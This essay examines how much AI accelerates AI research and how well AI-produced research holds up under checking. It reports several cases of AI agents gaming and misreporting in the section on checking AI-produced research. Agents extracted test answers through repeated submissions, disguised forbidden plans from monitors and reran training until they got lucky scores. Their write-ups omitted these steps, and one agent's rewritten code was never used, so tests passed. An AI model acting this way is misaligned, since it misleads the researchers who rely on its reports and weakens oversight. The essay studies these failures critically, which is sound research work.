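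The wording of this survey could have led staff to understate what AI can do, while people who overestimate their own speedup overstate it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Other surveys asked staff how much more productive AI made them. *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one Anthropic system card gave a median twofold gain among heavy users and a mean above threefold. The gap implies that a few people gave very high answers. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, reported a roughly fourfold gain.

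Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that nobody outside the company could tell what this meant. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, distinguished several things that a fourfold gain could refer to:

- AI is as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many staff.
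- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

Having everyone work four times as fast is worth much more than having four times as many people, because the larger group would have to coordinate. Last week's work may also include tasks that nobody would have done without AI. The academic with the website would answer 3.9 on that definition, but only about 1.1 if asked how much faster she would have to do everything to achieve as much without AI.

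Redwood then worked out what would follow if Anthropic's staff really did everything four times as fast. Faster staff do not speed up AI progress in proportion, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and because some progress comes from using more computing power to train each model. Redwood's rough formula is:

rate of AI progress = ⅔ × (labour speedup)^0.55 + ⅓

The rate is 1 without AI's help. The exponent of 0.55 reflects the limited supply of computing power for experiments. The final third is progress from larger training runs, and the formula assumes that faster staff do not affect it. A fourfold labour speedup would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood considers exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible, which for the same speedup give a rate between 1.3 and 2.1.

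Anthropic had written that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one it observed, or about fortyfold. By Redwood's formula, a little over fivefold would be enough. So Anthropic either had a very different model of AI progress or did not mean that its staff did everything four times as fast. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the labour speedup was 1.55 times, and thought well-informed Anthropic staff would give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4.

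To get better answers, Redwood would survey staff who fully understand the definitions, even if they are not typical. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity. These respondents would at least be answering the same question, but neither organisation has shown that the respondents' estimates are more accurate.

### From lines of code to research output

Computer logs don't depend on anyone's memory. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production software. Compared with the average for 2021 to 2024, each contributor added 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second.

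Nobody thinks that eight times as much code means eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's July note on Anthropic's researchers, tried to work out what it does mean. (The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree.) He started from the formula that links the speedup in coding (g) to research output (U) through σ, how well extra code makes up for a lack of other work. Outsiders know neither g nor σ for Anthropic, but they do know how much code output rose. If M is that increase, then:

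M = g^σ × U^(1 − σ)

Code output rises when people produce more code per hour, and also when they spend more of their hours coding. Kwa assumed that people divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, and that they spent half of it coding before AI. Putting M = 8 into both formulas gives these results:

| How well code replaces other work (σ) | Coding speedup (g) | Time now spent coding | Research output (U) |
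|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Well (2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If extra code is a poor replacement for other work, people will move most of their time out of coding, so they could produce eight times the code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. If it is a good replacement, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out, so research output is close to 2.8 times its old level in every row.

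The result is much more sensitive to the other assumptions. When σ is 1, research output increases by a factor of 8^β, where β is the share of time people spent coding before AI. If that share was 30% instead of half, the factor falls to 1.9, and if it was 70%, the factor rises to 4.3. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it.

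Kwa also had to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added about 1.8 times as many lines on the AI tasks, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4 times, and research output roughly doubles. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the growth during 2026, because AI was already writing most of the code by late 2025, and he doesn't think the newer models write much longer code.

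Nate Rush of METR suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and research output would rise by a factor of only about 1.6. Kwa still thinks the true factor is probably above 2 and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, partly because his model leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

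Kwa's model also assumes that people divide their time well, which they won't do if they overestimate how much AI helps with code. The model would treat the extra code they write as a sign that code had become more valuable, and so overestimate the gain in research. Kwa concedes that people may also spend more time on code because AI has made writing it more fun. An estimate from logs can therefore contain some of the same misjudgement as a survey.

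An average of eight also doesn't describe a typical person, because it is the total amount of code divided by the number of contributors, and a few people who run many agents could account for much of the increase. An individual's log is more informative. A researcher who believes she codes ten times as fast with AI, but whose log shows only twice as much code from the same number of hours, is probably wrong. If the log shows ten times as much, she is right about the quantity, but she still doesn't know how long the useful part would have taken her to write by hand.

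Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 is even harder to convert into a speedup. If Claude's share took no human time and the staff did the other 74% exactly as they would have without AI, total output would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times what the staff could have produced alone. But people spend time directing and checking the work Claude leads, which would lower the figure, and Claude also helps with the rest, which would raise it. We can't calculate the size of either effect from the percentage. The estimate describes how the company divides its work, so a researcher could not use it to check her own sense of speed.

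### More code than finished software

Researchers can measure output by counting finished work instead of lines of code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that compares software developers with and without AI tools. Using AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. More new apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

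The researchers' explanation is that AI helps most at the start of software development, and the code then has to go through slower steps led by people. Suppose writing the code used to take a third of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changes. A release then takes about 79% as long as before, so the developer can finish 27% more releases in the same time, close to the 30% increase that the study found.

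A developer in that position could be right to feel almost three times as fast while writing code, yet finish only about a quarter more software. The feeling would be mistaken only if the developer took it to describe the amount of software finished. Counts of finished work are therefore useful for checking a claim that AI has tripled someone's output, but poor for checking a claim that it has made coding faster.

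The download figures are weaker evidence against AI's usefulness than they seem. People have limited time for apps, so developers could release twice as many good ones without total downloads rising much. Releases are also an imperfect measure of value, since one can fix a typo and another can add a major feature. Research has no standard unit like a release. An afternoon's experiment may be worth more than a paper, so counting experiments or papers would measure only how much a researcher completed.

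### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve, rather than how individual researchers perform. METR did this for Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and test scores, including those of unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

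The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, after October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these fitted about equally well.

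The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this might be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR allowed for this uncertainty in its overall judgement and said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that the extra speed did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress doubled, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

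News reports tended to drop METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica (2026) was more careful, noting in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Progress on those tasks may be a poor guide to how quickly models improve at judging whether an experiment was worth running.

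Readers can't check most of the case for METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said these could help other developers move faster. METR could still list the kinds of evidence it had seen, but it conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

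Bot Mutiny also lists some facts that bear on METR's independence. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment but supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These facts do not show that the estimate is wrong, but they matter more than usual because so much of the evidence is secret.

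METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public statements. In August, the company had said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

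The difference mattered because the company's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The company's private estimate was close to METR's, so it does not seem to have misjudged its progress badly, and the understatement was mostly in what it chose to publish.

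Some people outside the AI labs who study AI research for a living have underestimated how much AI speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

A company's overall pace might also show whether its staff's estimates of their own speed are believable. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

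In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, argued that a figure of this size is plausible. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Cotra thought this matched the polls surprisingly well.

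Her argument is right that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speedup in labour. But the match with the polls is weak support for either number, because small changes in the estimated pace of progress lead to large changes in the result. Redwood's formula, used in reverse, shows how large they are if faster staff caused all of the acceleration:

| METR's estimate of the pace of progress | Labour speedup it would imply |
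|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest of the alternative analyses) | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times (other developers' models included) | 2.4 times |
| 1.9 times (main analysis) | 4.7 times |
| 2.9 times (highest of the alternative analyses) | 11.6 times |

Under this formula, an average of 12 is slightly above what even the highest estimate would imply. It is more plausible if discoveries have become harder to make, as Cotra argues. The staff may also have answered a different question. Someone thinking of the week's tasks, including those nobody would have done by hand, could truthfully answer 12 while contributing far less than 12 times as much to the company's progress.

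Even a precise company-wide average could not confirm or refute one researcher's estimate of her own speedup. An average labour speedup of five could come from everyone working five times as fast, or from a minority with large teams of agents while their colleagues gained almost nothing. Anthropic's benchmark scores would be the same in both cases. A researcher who had gained almost nothing, but mistook the company's progress for her own, would also give the same answers as one who did work five times as fast.

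## What happened when AI-produced research was checked

Surveys and logs can show how much research people produce with AI, but not whether the research is right. Checking that requires someone to rerun the experiments, read the code or already know the answer. Several teams checked AI-produced research in these ways in 2026. Some of the work was excellent and some was worthless, and the AI's own description of the work was often a poor guide to its quality.

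### A score that agents could query

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave Claude agents an open problem in alignment: how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model labelled the training data, making mistakes, and a larger model learned from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

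gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

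The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' computers, but they let agents submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Every question had two possible answers, so an agent could change one prediction, resubmit and learn the right answer from whether the score went up. Agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next generation. In the coding dataset, agents ran the programs to see which worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher.

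None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten across hundreds of hours of work. A common safeguard is to test a method on different kinds of questions from those used in training, but some of the maths and coding shortcuts worked on those too. Someone who saw only the final 0.97 could not have told how much of it came from such tricks.

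Wen and colleagues got better evidence by applying two of the agents' ideas to maths and coding datasets that the agents had not worked on, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea worked on both, and the other worked only on maths. They also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but it gained only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not adapted it well, but also concluded that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

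### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner closed several of these loopholes in the August 2026 project, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and never saw the test questions. For each of the ten failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small model, trying to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks at once.

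The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, an ordinary average would give it 53%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by fixing only the easy benchmarks.

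The best methods closed between 26% of the distance, for sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), according to Chen and colleagues. Deception was in between, at 82%. The researchers then ran three further tests:

- On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
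- The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.
- The trained models usually behaved better in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents awkward situations for another and then grades its worst response.

These results are good, and they are stronger evidence than the agents' own scores. But the same Claude model invented the audit situations and graded the responses, so a blind spot in that model could have affected both steps.

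A monitoring model searched the full record of each attempt, including the agent's private reasoning, for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever was flagged. Opus confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten used training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight the agent had disguised a forbidden plan (some methods fell into more than one group). The researchers did not report any of the 39 as a winner.

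A person who read only the agents' descriptions would probably have missed the disguised plans, because the agents had worded the descriptions to hide those plans. The 2.4% also includes only the cheating the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues concede that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Resubmitting works because scores are partly luck. If 150 equally good methods are each scored with a typical random error of two points, the highest-scoring one will, on average, look about five points better than it is. The same effect inflates the results of honest searches. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which there were human ideas, but it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The 28 experienced researchers who supplied the human ideas had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, so Chen and colleagues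 don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and AI.

The paper's abstract says that the methods preserve general capability, but an appendix shows that all ten winning methods made models worse at following precise instructions, a problem unrelated to cheating. With five of them, scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the capability check because it used only 200 instruction-following questions, too few to reject a method unless the score fell by about 11 to 13 points. Any single drop could be chance, but drops with all ten methods are hard to explain that way. The researchers report all this openly, but not in the abstract.

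In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This time the agent was trying to improve the Petri audit score, so the audits were no longer an independent test.

### Two papers graded by people who knew the question

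Few research questions come with a benchmark, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used reviewers who had already spent months on the same problem. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 a central question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. Each paper's authors then graded the agent's paper on their question as if it were a submission to a leading conference.

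One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer match what it was built for. The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped the ambitious ideas within ten hours. When the results were disappointing, they narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

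The agents were much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues also read the code and logs, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to make their results look better. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time.

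A casual reader would have noticed that something was wrong, since the papers were hard to follow and longer than the conference allows. Some of the deeper flaws were also visible, as an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper raised many of the experts' objections and did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. But it listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports, so someone who read only those reports would have had too favourable an impression of the work.

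Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. A reviewer that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero, even though it cannot tell good papers from bad ones.

Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would write a paper deserving at least a weak acceptance. Of the eleven who described how the agents might fail, nine expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and seven expected them to cherry-pick results or manipulate the statistics. The agents did neither. These specialists underestimated the agents' engineering and honesty, whereas the developers METR studied overestimated how much AI helped them.

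Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close, as they acknowledge. The researchers published the reviews and got similar results when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers' objections were so basic that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, but stronger models have come out since.

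Reviewers who don't know that AI wrote a paper avoid one source of bias, but they usually know less about the question and spend less time on it. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so a single acceptance is weak evidence of quality. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system whose developers submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, where one passed peer review. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports on four attempts to produce a paper autonomously. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted at a new venue that required AI systems as first authors.

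In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), only AI reviewers judged the agents' five papers. They rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop, but below main-conference standard. Nobody had compared these reviewers' verdicts with human decisions, so the scores are hard to interpret.

### Misleading reports of weak results

The agents in those two experiments wrote poor papers but did not disguise their failures, unlike the agents described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. It compared their results with those of a recent technique, devised by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or had internet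 access. Each could use 3,000 hours of GPU time.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from the human technique. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared the two methods after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than these. They had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their records show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own. Both write-ups described the methods at length but left out that they did little or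 were mostly not new.

A casual reader would have missed the problems, because the write-ups contained no directly false statements. Epoch's researchers found the problems by examining the submissions and the agents' records. They concluded that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which would use up much of the time the agent saved.

Two newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human technique during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of that technique. Its write-up didn't mention the technique, although Astra had searched for the technique's name in the code it was given. The study covers only one technique, so it is better evidence of how agents can mislead than of how often they fail.

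GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently in the repeat experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and plainly reported a negative result. But METR (2026), which tested the model on software tasks before its release, detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The difference may be because Epoch and METR gave the model a score to raise, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper. A few experiments can't establish that, but they do show that a model that is honest on one kind of task may not be honest on another.

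### Code that passes its tests and work that looks finished

Automatic tests can also make software look more finished than it is. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to use. Typical problems were missing tests and documentation, or code that did not meet the project's standards. In a larger comparison published in 2026, METR asked project maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests of a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR accounted for how they sometimes reject good human work. Some rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

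The models in METR's larger comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but they still fall short when people judge the whole task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI by the same standards as human work on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%.

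*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes in more detail what can go wrong. Ryan Greenblatt based it mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. All the existing tests passed, because nothing they tested had changed. The model called this an "additive approach", and admitted only in response to a direct question that it had not made the conversion.

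In another case, AI agents built a set of reasoning questions that gave away part of the answer. When Greenblatt asked for examples, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw. It pointed out the flaw immediately, but only when he asked whether there were any issues.

He also used other AI models as reviewers, which helped but did not solve the problem. The write-ups sometimes led a reviewer to conclude that a failed task had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told it to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated could look better than honest ones while achieving less, so picking the run with the best review could mean picking a worse run.

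Greenblatt wrote that working with these models often feels like making good progress, until it becomes clear that the work was going much less well. METR's developers similarly misjudged their speed, but in Greenblatt's cases the false impression came at least partly from the AI's account of its work.

His evidence is one expert's experience, and he says his use is unusual. He gives models long, difficult tasks that are hard to check, and he often can't tell whether a failure comes from bad motives or lack of ability. He thought there was about a 70% chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year, but that similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree. Epoch's results with newer models six months later suggest that overselling continued.

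### Results that held up

The automated alignment studies are the clearest successes among these cases, despite the gaming. Their agents produced methods that worked on unseen data, which is more than many published methods achieve when other people try them. Wen and colleagues also say that they needed far less time to understand and check the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. A researcher who dismissed all AI-produced work because of the gaming would have missed useful results.

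Physicists have no proof checker like Lean for most of their work, but many of their calculations have a single right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, the kind that might take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

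Here, a casual reader who trusted the answer key would have rejected correct work, the opposite of the mistake that Epoch's agents invited. Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a model makes one real mistake in 50 problems and the key is wrong on another three. The model will seem to have made four mistakes, but three of them will be errors in the key. With a weaker model that makes 20 mistakes, the same three errors would hardly affect the result.

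### What it costs to check

Finding an error took little effort in some of these cases and days of an expert's time in others. The table compares the quickest check for each kind of work with a more thorough one.

| Kind of work | Quick check | What it can miss | More thorough check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | run the proof checker | a formal statement that differs from the intended claim | read the statement and its definitions |
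| Calculation with one answer | compare it with a solution | errors in the solution | redo the calculation where they disagree |
| Training method | read the benchmark score | lucky reruns, leaked answers, harm to other abilities | repeat it on new data and read the agent's records |
| Change to software | run the tests | new code that nothing uses, poor quality | ask a maintainer to review it |
| Open-ended paper | read the paper | weak data, ideas abandoned too early | have an expert on the question spend days on it |

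Agents tended to do better work when it was easy to check, but not always. They did well on alignment benchmarks, which are easy to score, and badly on open-ended papers, perhaps because developers can train models with automatic feedback on work that is easy to check. But Epoch's agents also had a score to raise, and they achieved little. Easy checking also gave no protection when agents could exploit the checks. Wen and colleagues could score a method within moments, and their agents used this quick scoring to extract the answers.

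Alignment research includes almost every kind of work in the table. It is fairly easy to check whether training made a model deceive less on a known benchmark, but checking the work on the personas question required people who had spent months on it. None of these teams graded arguments about future models, the conceptual work that Carlsmith thought hardest to evaluate. The closest evidence is Greenblatt's impression that the models of early 2026 barely tried on conceptual and writing tasks.

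These cases can't show how often AI-produced research is wrong, because they aren't a random sample. Anthropic helped run both alignment studies, and an AI company has more reason to publish its models' successes than their failures. Greenblatt's examples are biased toward failures, because he was using models at the limit of their abilities and writing about what went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch chose questions hard enough to make publishable papers, so their agents' failures are weak evidence about routine experiments.

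Most of these teams examined work that people already had reason to doubt or that was part of a test. Researchers' ordinary results rarely get that much scrutiny. A laboratory could estimate its own error rate by thoroughly checking a random sample of the AI-assisted results its researchers had already accepted.

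## Does misjudged speed imply misplaced trust in alignment work?

Until a laboratory checks a random sample of its accepted results, it has to guess how many are wrong. METR's first trial seems to justify a pessimistic guess. If experienced developers couldn't tell that AI was slowing them down, alignment researchers may not be able to tell when it has given them a faulty result. Written out in full, the inference has five steps:

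1. People who work with AI misjudge how much time it saves them.
2. The impressions that mislead them about time, such as how smoothly the work went, also affect whether they think AI output is correct.
3. People who are wrong about the time AI saved will therefore also be wrong about the output in front of them.
4. Alignment researchers are like the people in the experiments.
5. Alignment research lacks the feedback that exposes accepted errors in other fields.

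If all five hold, alignment researchers who use AI are accepting faulty results without knowing it, and some of those results are reaching safety assessments.

Timed experiments support the claim that people misjudge their speed, but the errors go in both directions. METR's developers overestimated how much AI helped them, while the programmers in the Copilot experiment underestimated it. If we inferred from METR's result that developers trust AI's work too much, we would also have to infer that the Copilot group was too quick to reject good code, and one question about productivity is weak evidence for that.

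### From time to correctness

The claim that the same impressions drive both judgements rests on analogy. Processing fluency could plausibly affect both, but nobody seems to have measured both errors in the same people. Any link might also be weak. If an experiment found a correlation of 0.3 between how much people overestimate their speedup and how many wrong outputs they accept, the first would account for only 9% of the variance in the second.

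Researchers who misjudge how much AI speeds them up may also still judge its work accurately, because they can check the work directly. They can run a script, read it or hand it to a colleague, whereas estimating a speedup requires them to guess how long the task would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's study misjudged their speed but still rejected more than half of the AI's code.

The analogy is better for questions about safety, because there the reviewer is also missing an observation. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, AI developers can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does. They measure proxies, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model, and then judge what the results imply about situations they never observed. A researcher who decides that a model's good behaviour in a test would carry over to the real world is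 inferring something they haven't observed, much as the developers who misjudged their speed inferred a duration they hadn't observed. The error about speed is therefore a better warning about interpreting a safety test than about checking the code that ran it.

Misjudged speed could also let errors through more simply, by disrupting the schedule. A team might have 20 working days before a release and experiments that would take 15 days without AI. If it expects AI to cut them to nine days, it will plan on 11 days for checking. If AI then saves no time, only five days will remain, and the team will either delay the release or check less. This could happen even if misjudged speed and misplaced trust have no psychological cause in common. It is plausible, but no experiment has tested it either.

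The worry about correctness does not depend on evidence that people misjudge their speed. When experimenters gave people AI answers known to be right or wrong, people often accepted around half of the wrong ones, and training a model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing. Those findings would stand even if METR's developers had estimated their speed perfectly, so anyone who wants to know whether researchers accept faulty AI results can start there and skip the first three steps. The timing trials are still a reason not to treat a researcher's impression of AI as a measurement, since people with years of experience and no motive to deceive anyone were confidently wrong about their own work.

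### Are alignment researchers different?

Without those steps, the question is whether results from students and the general public apply to alignment researchers. These researchers know their subject, and part of their job is to look for ways a model might mislead people. They may also make more modest claims about how much AI helps them. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey. Jan Leike of Anthropic reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment managers there said in an informal poll in late 2025 that they would give up 10% to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

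If 75 to 90 people with AI are worth 100 without it, each person is worth about 1.1 to 1.3 times as much with AI. This estimate is modest, but nobody checked it against measured output, and managers may value staff for more than what they produce this year.

Expertise gives less protection if the experts don't agree on what good work looks like. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing research in their field is any good. In his view, this makes it hard even to say what "top-human-expert" alignment research would be. Alignment researchers who disagree about an argument may never get the equivalent of a biopsy that shows a radiologist misread a scan.

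Carlsmith adds that when people judge a colleague's work, they usually also have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get the right answer, not just to please a reviewer. They have much less evidence of this about an AI system, so they have to rely more on the work itself. Someone with a good record of judging human papers may therefore do worse on AI papers of the same quality. The nearest thing to a test of expert reviewers is the experiment on radiologists, who did badly because they followed made-up AI suggestions. No one has run a comparable experiment on alignment researchers, so the claim that they resemble the people studied is still partly an analogy.

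### When review stops removing errors

The table shows how much it would matter if researchers accepted more wrong results. In this hypothetical example, an AI agent produces 100 results, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reviewer accepts 95% of the right ones. The table compares the outcomes when the reviewer accepts 60% of the wrong ones and when the reviewer accepts 90%.

| | 60% of wrong results accepted | 90% of wrong results accepted |
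|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong results accepted | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong share of accepted work | 13.6% | 19.1% |
| Results sent back | 12 | 6 |

The rise from 13.6% to 19.1% matters more than its size suggests. Before review, 20% of the results were already wrong, so at the higher rate the review achieves almost nothing. The team would have trouble noticing, because it now sends back six results instead of 12, which looks to the team as if the AI has improved.

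The quality of the AI's work matters at least as much as the quality of the review. If 40 of the 100 results were wrong and the reviewer still accepted 60% of those, 29.6% of the accepted work would be wrong, which is more than in either column.

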